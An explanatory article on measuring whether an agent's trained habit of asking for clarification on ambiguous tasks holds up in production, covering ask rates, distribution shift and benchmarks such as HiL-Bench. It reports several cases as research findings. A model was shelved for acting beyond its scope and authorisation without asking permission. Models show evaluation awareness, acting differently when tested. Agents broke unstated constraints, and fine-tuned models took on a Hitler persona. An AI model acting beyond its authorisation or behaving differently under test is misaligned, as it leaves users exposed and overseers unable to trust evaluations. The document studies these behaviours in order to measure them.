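# Does a trained behaviour hold up in deployment? Telling persistence from drift, with deferring on ambiguity as the case

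## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gets its general abilities from training on a large amount of text. Its developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or scored attempts so that it responds to certain situations in a particular way. Deferring on ambiguity is one such trained behaviour. When an instruction leaves open something that matters and the model cannot settle it alone, the model asks the person in charge before acting. Before release, the developer checks for this behaviour with a test suite, a fixed set of tasks for which someone has already worked out whether asking is right. After release, the model is in production, which means that real users are giving it tasks, and nobody chose those tasks to resemble the suite. A good score on the suite is therefore only indirect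 evidence of how the model behaves in production, and it becomes more indirect as users find new things to do with the model.

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes an agent (a model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps) to do office work and coding, and to ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. The company also gives the agent a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The agent asks on 79% of the ambiguous tasks in the test suite, and the company releases it. In production, the figure is 70% in the first week and 58% in the sixth, although nobody has retrained the model. An agent that still responds to any given task exactly as it did on the day of release could produce all three figures, so the decline alone doesn't show that the training has worn off.

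*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, makes claims of this kind about a real product. It says the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can ask a question and continue with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. The page also notes that OpenAI ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompts and tools differ.

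Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that in internal tests the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This sort of fault can now stop a leading developer from releasing a model, and in this case OpenAI found it before any customer had the model. It is harder to catch an agent that passes its tests but asks less often six weeks later.

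### The ask rate is a weighted average

The ask rate is the share of ambiguous tasks on which the model asks before acting. It needs to be reported with the over-asking rate, the share of clear tasks on which the model asks, because an agent that asked about every task would have a perfect ask rate but be useless. Jain described a similar tension in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, the failure to keep pursuing a task that hits friction, but would push ahead without asking the user for permission.

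The company's agent meets three types of ambiguous task. Some are missing information, such as "book a room for the review" with no date. Some can be read in several ways. For example, "clean up the customer list" could mean merging duplicates or deleting people who have stopped buying. Others contain contradictory instructions, as when a user wants a configuration file left alone but also wants a longer timeout, which requires changing that file. The agent handles missing information well and contradictory instructions poorly.

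| Type of ambiguity | Ask rate | Share of the test suite | Share of production, week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Several readings | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Contradictory instructions | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| **Overall ask rate** | | **79%** | **70%** |

The last line follows from the others. If p(type) is the share of ambiguous tasks that belong to a type, and r(type) is the ask rate on that type, the overall ask rate is

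R = Σ p(type) × r(type), summed over the types.

For the suite this gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 79. For the first week of production it gives 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 70. The whole nine-point gap comes from the change in the task mix, which is the set of shares p(type). The agent asks exactly as often on each type as it did in the suite, and the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it computes its replies, are frozen throughout.

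With the three rates held at 90, 70 and 40, the overall figure can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, so a change in mix alone could explain the 58% of week 6. A mix of 15/35/50 would produce exactly that figure, but so would the week 1 mix with a twelve-point fall in the ask rate on every type. To split the twelve-point fall among its causes, the company needs the mix and the separate rates for week 6, and the overall figure contains neither. The overall figure can also stay steady while rates fall. If the mix had gone back to 60/30/10 while the rates on the first two types each dropped by ten points, R would still have been 70%.

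People who monitor classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, have long faced this problem. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) point out that accuracy and several related scores depend on how common each class is, so they change when the class proportions change, even if the classifier itself has not changed. Standard detectors that track an error rate can then raise false alarms. Prati and de Faria instead track recall, the share of true cases of a class that the classifier finds, and specificity, the share of other cases that it leaves out. Neither depends directly on how common the class is. On synthetic streams and four real datasets, a detector built on these rates, with a separate memory for each class, raised no excess false alarms when only the class proportions had changed.

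The ask rate is a recall, since it counts only tasks that are in fact ambiguous, and the over-asking rate is one minus a specificity. Neither changes merely because ambiguous tasks as a whole become rarer or more common. But the ask rate can still change when the mix of ambiguous tasks changes, because it pools types on which the agent behaves very differently. This is a reason to track the rate for each of the three types separately, although each rate then has a smaller sample. In week 1, for example, the rate for contradictory instructions is based on only a fifth of the ambiguous tasks.

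### What can change outside the system

Each r(type) is also an average. It is the mean of a(x), the probability that the system asks when it receives task x, over the tasks of that type that arrive. The system includes the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the memory and the settings. The task x is everything the user supplies, including the instruction and any attached files. The company can try to keep a(x) fixed by not changing the system, but it does not choose the tasks. A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs the company used to train or test the model and the inputs that come later.

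Researchers classify such shifts by what changes and what stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a scheme that Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed in 2012, where X is the inputs and Y is the right answers. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, so different tasks arrive but the right response to any given task stays the same. The agent's users might start sending instructions in Portuguese, or workbooks with forty sheets when those in the suite had three. The types of ambiguity are familiar, but if the agent notices fewer ambiguities in this material, r(type) falls even though the system hasn't changed.

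*Prior probability shift* is a change in the proportions of the classes while P(X|Y), the make-up of each class, stays the same. If types of ambiguity are treated as the classes, the move from 60/30/10 to 30/50/20 is a shift of this kind, and the separate rates hold because P(X|Y) does not change. However, P(Y|X) may change, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes. Suppose that nearly everyone who wrote "clean up the customer list" used to want duplicates merged, and that half of them now want old customers deleted. Neither group has altered how it writes, but guessing that a user wants duplicates merged was once fairly safe and is now right only about half the time, so the agent ought to ask.

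In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. For example, the company might adopt a rule that all reports go out as PDFs. A question about file format that was appropriate in week 1 would then be unnecessary in week 6. An agent that kept asking it would have a higher over-asking rate, even though its behaviour had not changed. A new rule on approvals could have the opposite effect, turning clear tasks into ones where the agent must stop and ask. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, notes that changes in the inputs and in the right answers occur together in many applications.

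A suite can also differ from production because its tasks look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that if the model then adjusts to what the evaluator seems to want, the test may overstate or understate how often it misbehaves in production. In the notation above, a(x) then depends partly on cues in x that are unrelated to the ambiguity. The GPT-6.2 system card (the developer's safety report on the model), quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

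### Four verdicts

A fall in the recorded ask rate can lead to any of four findings. The company can help tell some of them apart with a replay, which means running stored tasks again on the current system. The third column below gives the expected result of replaying the week-1 tasks, ignoring chance variation.

| Verdict | What has happened | Replay of week-1 tasks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The system still defers as intended, on old types of task and on new ones | 70% again | Work out the expected rate for the new mix |
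| Transfer failure | The system has not changed, but it never learned to defer on the types of task it now meets | 70% again | Train and test on those types |
| Drift | The system's response to the same inputs has changed | A different rate | Find what changed in the system and reverse it |
| Measurement artefact | The recorded rate moved because the way of measuring it changed or erred | 70% again, if the same method labels both runs | Repair the measurement |

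Whether a change of mix counts as persistence or transfer failure depends on what the developer intended for each type, and many developers will not have written that down. If the company always regarded 40% on contradictory instructions as acceptable, the behaviour persists even though heavier traffic of that type lowers R. If it wanted 80%, the agent never learned to handle those instructions as intended, and the suite gave them a weight of only a tenth.

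Behaviour can drift without any change to the model's weights. If an operator adds a line to the system prompt about finishing tasks promptly, the ask rate may fall immediately on every type. An agent with a memory may also accumulate six weeks of notes that affect how it interprets an instruction.

Measurement can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. The grader, the model or person who labels each reply as "asked" or "did not ask", may start to label replies such as "I'll assume March unless you object" differently. Prati and de Faria discuss two further sources of error that apply here. One is that a rare class can be absent from a short window. If no contradictory instructions arrive in a given week, the rate of asking about them is zero divided by zero, and software that prints this as 0% will show a collapse. The other is selective labelling. If the company finds its ambiguous tasks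 through user complaints, it will mostly find tasks on which the agent did not ask, since users have less cause to complain when it did, and the recorded rate will be too low.

### Why "drift" needs a narrow meaning

Much of the literature calls all of these things drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports that researchers have defined concept drift differently and kept introducing new terms since Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise the vocabulary. *Learning under Concept Drift* applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which covers every shift described above. Other work separates "virtual" drift, in the inputs, from "real" drift, in the right answers, but *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists four other names for the first and three for the second. Some of this looseness is deliberate.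 *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) keeps a broad definition of covariate drift, as any change in P(X), alongside a "pure" form, so that a single case can still be described as including two kinds of drift.

In nearly all of this work, the drift is in the data, and the classifier may not have changed. Writing on agents tends to use "drift" for a change in the system's own behaviour. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines agent drift as a progressive degradation of behaviour over long interactions, and proposes an Agent Stability Index with twelve components to detect it. One component holds the task fixed by comparing outputs for equivalent inputs. But a quarter of the index's weight goes to patterns of tool use, including changes in how often the agent calls each tool from one window of interactions to the next. A workflow that moves from collecting figures to writing them up would lower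 that part of the score even if the agent handled each request just as it would have at the start.

All 847 of Rath's workflows were simulations, so the results cannot show how common drift is in deployed agents. The reported fall in task success, from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, illustrates how much drift might reduce performance under the model's assumptions.

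## Defining deferral on ambiguity so that it can be measured

Two people who disagree about which tasks are ambiguous, or about which replies count as asking, will calculate different ask rates for the same agent. If the company changes its mind on either point between week 1 and week 6, the recorded rate will change even if the agent has not. The company therefore needs to write down both definitions before it starts counting.

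### Which tasks are ambiguous

The company's three types of ambiguity match those in HiL-Bench, a benchmark (a public test set for comparing models) from the data company Scale AI. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps, which they call blockers, into each of 300 coding and database tasks. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that gives no duration. Another 36% are requests with several readings, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a task that asks for statistics on northern California schools but names southern ones.

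A task can be clear even if its wording leaves something out. "Book a room for the review" is clear if the date is in the user's calendar and the agent can open it. Trinh and colleagues accepted a blocker only if the agent could neither find the answer in its environment nor guess it, and a wrong answer would spoil the work. They rejected gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as three retries. They also kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time when they could not ask. These rules make the labels dependable, but they exclude the many everyday cases where a guess is usually right.

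Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, classify gaps by what they concern. They took 48 fully specified tasks and wrote six variants of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, asking for "a suitable summary" makes the goal ambiguous, while naming the file without saying what to produce leaves the goal out. An agent succeeds only if it completes the original task and obeys all the original constraints, including any that the variant omits. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs on the full tasks. The success rates on the variants were much lower:

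| What the gap concerns | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints on what the agent may do | 33.7% | 0.0% |

When constraints were missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, and they broke a constraint in every one of those runs. But an agent that has never seen a rule against opening a certain file may have no reason to ask about it. If the company counts such tasks as ambiguous, its ask rate will partly measure how well users state their rules. It would do better to count a task as ambiguous only if a careful colleague with the same files and tools would have noticed the gap. It can put undetectable gaps in a separate category.

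Gaps also differ in their consequences. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three classes of task in LHAW, a benchmark of 285 underspecified tasks (Pu and colleagues, 2026). An "outcome-critical" gap makes the agent fail, a "divergent" one leads to a valid result that the user did not intend, and a "benign" one does no harm. For the company's purposes, a task with a benign gap counts as clear, because nothing important is left unspecified.

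### Which replies count as asking

An agent that receives "clean up the customer list" could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What the agent does | Counts as asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks whether to merge duplicates or delete lapsed customers | Yes |
| Asks and continues | Asks the same question and corrects postcodes in the meantime | Yes, if none of that work depends on the answer |
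| Acts on a stated assumption | Merges duplicates and explains that it took the instruction to mean this | No |
| Acts silently | Merges duplicates and reports that the list is clean | No |
| Refuses | Declines the task and stops | No |

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra giving the second response in Codex. Neither a stated assumption nor a silent guess counts as asking, but the company should record them separately because a user who can see an assumption has a chance to correct it. A reply such as "I'll assume March unless you object" counts as asking if the agent then waits, and as a stated assumption if it carries on.

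Agents also ask different kinds of questions. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents ask before acting and sorts their responses into act, ask, request and refuse. Of the runs that the researchers followed up, 227 had ended in a question. In 120 of these, the agent only asked for permission. In the other 107, it offered alternatives, asked about timing, or asked for both permission and information. Approval resolved 97.5% of the plain permission questions. But a "yes" to "Shall I clean up the list now?" doesn't tell the agent which customers to remove. An agent that asked for permission before every task would have a perfect ask rate without noticing any ambiguity, so the company should count only questions about what is unclear.

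The grader must also judge what the agent did, because an agent that can recognise ambiguity may not act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models answered the questions in one condition and judged whether they were ambiguous in another. When judging, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering, even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5%, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered that figure further.

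Part of this gap arises because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called everything ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous questions. The 5% is also a poor guide to what the company's agent would do, because the models are old (they include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Su and Cardie did not fine-tune them to ask. Still, an agent that seldom asks could score very well on a test suite that had it label instructions as clear or ambiguous.

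### When asking is right

Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely it is to guess wrong and on what a wrong guess would cost. Let q be the probability that its best guess is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

q × L > c, or equivalently q > c / L.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If the agent's best guess is to merge duplicates, and undoing a mistaken merge takes ten minutes, the agent should ask when the chance of error, q, is above 20%. If its best guess is to delete lapsed customers, and restoring them takes five hours, the threshold is 2/300, or about 0.7%. If the agent might still make the error after hearing the answer, q should include only the part of the risk that the answer removes.

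Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, built a game that assigns points to guesses and questions. A model places coloured blocks according to instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who give 20 instructions each. Twelve of each speaker's instructions leave out a colour or a number, and the natural guess is that the new structure matches the previous one. This guess is always right for Pia but wrong for eight of Lisa's twelve incomplete instructions. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. A wrong guess therefore scores 20 points less than a right one, so asking gives a higher expected score when the chance of error is above 5/20, or 25%. Over the twelve incomplete instructions, always making the natural guess would earn 120 points with Pia and lose 40 with Lisa. Always asking would earn 60 with either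 speaker, provided that the model builds correctly once it has the answer. A model that had learned how the speakers differ would therefore guess when Pia's instructions are incomplete and ask when Lisa's are.

None of the three models did this. GPT-5.1 asked an average of 0.25 questions in Pia's block and none in Lisa's, and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked 11.75 with Pia and 12 with Lisa, and reached 85.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 with Pia and 9.5 with Lisa, and reached 89.4%. In a separate version of the game, where models rated their confidence and could not ask questions, GPT-5.1's ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia on a four-point scale. Its confidence therefore reflected the difference between the speakers, even though it had not asked Lisa more questions. People did adapt. The 40 participants who asked at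 least one question did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

In a pilot where asking questions carried no penalty, the models asked on almost every incomplete instruction. An agent's ask rate therefore depends partly on the penalty it has been led to expect for asking.

The game also shows why a falling ask rate is not always a fault. If the company's agent has stored in memory that one user always wants duplicates merged, that user's "clean up the customer list" is no longer ambiguous to the agent, and it is right to stop asking. But a grader who sees only the instruction will record a failure, so the grader also needs to see what was in the agent's memory at the time.

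### When in the task the question comes

An answer is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. To measure this effect, Gulati and colleagues took 84 task variants from LHAW, disabled the agents' tool for asking questions, and supplied the missing information as a user message at a set point in the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on two of their three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks using software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). "Input" means the data the agent should work on.

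| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. These figures support that for inputs on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro even an answer at 90% of the run was better than none. Each row rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so differences of a few points mean little. The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work and is the closest to the company's case. Timing made no clear difference there, and agents mostly failed even with full instructions. The safest reading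 is that early answers tend to help most, since on the two benchmarks in the table an answer at 10% of the run was at least as useful as a later one for every kind of missing information.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task was underspecified, so the 52% only measures how often it asked. Some of the gaps were benign, and questions about those may have been unnecessary, but the 52% doesn't separate those questions from the others.

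### Why the suite needs clear tasks

Asking too many questions is also a failure, because it wastes the user's time and can make using the agent slower than doing the work by hand. To detect it, the company needs tasks on which the agent should ask no questions. The best control for an ambiguous task is the same task with the missing information supplied, as in the fully specified versions that Huang and colleagues wrote. If the agent asks about both versions, it is probably reacting to something other than the ambiguity, such as the length of the instruction or the word "delete". *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) also uses paired cases, and weights the scores by how serious a wrong escalation is.

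Suppose the company's agent receives 1,000 tasks, 100 of them ambiguous, and has an ask rate of 79% and an over-asking rate of 5%. It asks on 79 ambiguous tasks and 45 clear ones. Its precision, the share of these tasks that are ambiguous, is therefore 64%. An agent that asked on every task would have an ask rate of 100% but a precision of only 10%.

### HiL-Bench and its score

Trinh and colleagues combine the two sides into one number. In HiL-Bench, recall is the share of a task's blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a blocker. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

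Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. If a task has five blockers and an agent uncovers four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, which is 14.5%.

The agent asks questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". On questions that people had labelled, this judge had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it occasionally rejects a relevant question. It also credits each question with at most one blocker, even if the question covers two.

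An agent can discover most blockers only as it works. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks but no way to inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A suite of one-line instructions would therefore miss much of what HiL-Bench tests, which is whether an agent will stop partway through a job.

The following scores come from the paper's main results table, which gives best pass rates of 39.3% on database tasks and 9.4% on software tasks. The paper's text gives these as 38% and 12%. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

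| Model and domain | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
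| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, these agents are told in the system prompt that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should use the tool for anything they can't resolve. But the drop in pass rates exaggerates what would happen in ordinary work, because the benchmark contains only gaps that agents cannot guess, and an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass. An agent that had an independent 61% chance of finding each blocker would find all four in a typical task in only about 14% of attempts.

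Counting questions is not enough to measure deferral. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task and GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5, but Claude found only about one and a half times as many blockers. Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models on these tasks but also the highest pass rate, so a higher Ask-F1 does not guarantee a higher pass rate.

Newer models have done better. In the paper's fuller list of results, GPT-5.5 has 53% recall and 53% precision across both domains and passes 29% of tasks. On software tasks, its recall is 55% and it passes 32%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Scale AI's leaderboard, which does not include GPT-5.5, lists Claude Opus 4.7 first with 27.67% (±5.32 points) but ranks it level with the next three models. Neither list includes GPT-6 Astra.

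Ask-F1 is useful for comparing models on a fixed set of tasks, but less suitable for following one agent over time. Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the score does not show how often an agent asks when nothing is missing. The company could add clear tasks and calculate the score per task, but precision, like accuracy, depends on how common ambiguous tasks are. In the example above, the company's agent would have an Ask-F1 of 71%. If 300 of the 1,000 tasks were ambiguous instead of 100, its precision would rise to 87% and its Ask-F1 to 83%, even though its ask rate and over-asking rate stayed the same.

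### The same model can ask more or less often

A measured ask rate depends on the whole system, not only the model. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and manage its use of tools. Each combination of model and harness attempted seven versions of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Averaged over the six kinds of gap, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Ask rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of NullClaw. A company that replaced its harness in week 4 could see its ask rate fall by more than half while using the same model.

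Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished. To estimate how well agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same model, harness and task under full instructions. This substitution raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 points when constraints were missing. The estimate assumes that the user's reply would have supplied everything the agent lacked, but a reply to one narrow question often would not.

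### What to record for each task

The company can calculate all of these rates later if it keeps a short record of each task. The last column shows an entry for one request to clean up the customer list.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Missing information, several readings, contradictory instructions, or clear | Several readings |
| Stakes | The likely cost of a wrong guess, compared with the cost of a question | Five hours to restore deleted customers, against two minutes for a question |
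| Response | Asked and waited, asked and continued, stated an assumption, acted silently, or refused | Asked and waited |
| Timing | How far into the run the question came, and whether the agent had already done work that depended on the answer | Step 3 of 20, before it changed any entries |
| Usefulness | Whether the question addressed the gap, and whether the answer settled it | Yes to both, as the user wanted duplicates merged |

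The person who labels a task's type and stakes should see the files, tools and memory that the agent had, but not its response, because reading a good question about a task can make it easy to decide that the task was ambiguous. In the test suite, this labelling happens once, before release. In production, the company must first find the ambiguous tasks. It should also keep the full transcript with each record, so that it can relabel earlier weeks if it changes its definition of asking, and compare them fairly with new ones.

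## Does the trained behaviour carry over to tasks unlike the training tasks?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until the model responds as intended on the training tasks, but it does not directly constrain its behaviour on other tasks. How the agent handles an unfamiliar request depends on the general rule it picked up in training. The company cannot tell from the training scores what that rule is, because several rules could produce the same scores.

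### Several rules can fit the same training data

Suppose the company trained its agent on two kinds of request. In the ambiguous ones, the wording was vague and a wrong guess would have caused a large loss. In the clear ones, the wording was precise and a mistake would have been easy to undo. An agent could get all of these right by asking whenever the wording is vague, or by asking whenever the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from asking (q × L > c).

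| Request | Wording | Cost of a wrong guess | "Ask when the wording is vague" | "Ask when a wrong guess is costly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the customer list" | Vague | Hours of repair | Asks | Asks |
| "Rename this file budget-2026" | Precise | A few seconds | Acts | Acts |
| "Make the heading a bit bigger" | Vague | A few seconds | Asks | Acts |
| "Email the Q3 price list to all customers", when the folder holds two different Q3 price lists | Precise | Wrong prices sent to every customer | Acts | Asks |

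Training covered only requests like cleaning up the list and renaming the file, on which the two rules agree. An agent that had learned the wording rule would ask needlessly about the heading and send out a price list without checking. As requests like these last two became more common, its over-asking rate would rise and its ask rate would fall. The test suite would not detect this if its tasks came from the same source as the training data.

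The effect could be large. In the suite, the agent asks on 70% of tasks with several readings. Suppose all of those tasks are vaguely worded, but in a later week 40% of tasks with several readings look as precise as the price-list request. If the agent asks on only 10% of the precise-looking ones, its overall ask rate on tasks with several readings would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. This would be a transfer failure, since the agent would still respond to the old tasks as before.

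Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it often passed the coin and carried on to the end. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had taught the agent to prefer the coin. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for failures in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

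Chance can also affect which rule a model learns. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The data mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, the researchers added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping this would keep the model from taking on the persona when the prompt was absent. This worked in nine of the ten models. But when they changed the prompt to "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of replies. A test with no system prompt would have missed most of this difference.

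A developer can try to favour the intended rule by training on documents that explain it, as in alignment midtraining, or by adding training tasks on which the rival rules disagree. The developer then needs to test the model on tasks unlike those in the training set to see whether either method worked.

### Asking in a new domain

Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench to train a model as well as to test several. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. One run used 120 database tasks and another used 120 software tasks. They then tested the resulting models on 30 unseen tasks from each domain.

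The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of the blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a useful question therefore earned 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raised the expected reward if the chance of hitting a blocker was above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. This threshold does not depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Every blocker in HiL-Bench is serious enough to spoil the task, so the model could not learn from this training to distinguish serious gaps from trivial ones.

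The table gives Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined measure of precision and recall. The scores come from a chart in *HiL Bench*, Scale AI's edition of the paper, and the cross-domain values are approximate readings.

| Tested on | Before training | After training on the other domain | After training on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | about 30% | 46% |
| Software tasks | 4% | about 12% | 21% |

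The model gained about 12 points on database tasks after training on software tasks, compared with 28 after training on database tasks directly. It gained about 8 points on software tasks after training on database tasks, compared with 17 after training on software tasks directly. A little under half of the improvement therefore carried over each way. Training directly on a domain also raised the share of its tasks that the model passed, from 11% to 24% for databases and from 1% to 7% for software.

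In *HiL-Bench*, a post on Scale AI's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the transfer their most important finding. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, not just patterns specific to one domain. The results support a weaker conclusion. Training on the other domain produced less than half the gain of training on the same one, whereas if the model had learned a fully general skill, the two gains should have been about the same.

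The part that did carry over also has more than one explanation. The domains differed in subject matter, in some of the tools and in where an agent could find gaps. Database gaps could be in the question, the table descriptions, the business rules or the data, whereas software gaps were in the problem statement or the code. Contradictions made up 13% of database blockers and 31% of software blockers. But both domains used the same agent framework and the same `ask_human` tool, and every task contained several blockers that annotators had planted under the same quality rules. A model could improve in both domains by learning that the tool often returns useful answers and that a typical task needs several questions. The tests cannot rule this out because they included no clear tasks.

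The sample was also small. The thirty software tasks contain about 107 blockers, so a recall of 12% has a standard error of about three percentage points, even if the blockers are independent. The cross-domain gain on software is therefore encouraging but imprecisely measured.

### Asking about different kinds of question

A model trained on both clear and ambiguous tasks also has to learn when not to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, a training method that gives separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking something useful. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables. About 16% of these questions are ambiguous. For example, one asks for an amount without giving the year when the table covers both 2018 and 2019.

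The reward for when to ask relies on labels that mark each question as clear or ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it fails to do so or if it asks about a clear one. The reward for what to ask comes from a frozen reference model, and is proportional to

log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

A clarifying question is useful if the reply makes the correct answer more likely. After training on both rewards, the model asked on 87.3% of ambiguous PACIFIC questions and 26.0% of clear ones. When Li and colleagues removed the reward that depended on the labels, these rates fell to 17.1% and 3.6%. The label-based reward therefore accounted for most of the asking, so the trained behaviour depends heavily on what PACIFIC's annotators considered ambiguous.

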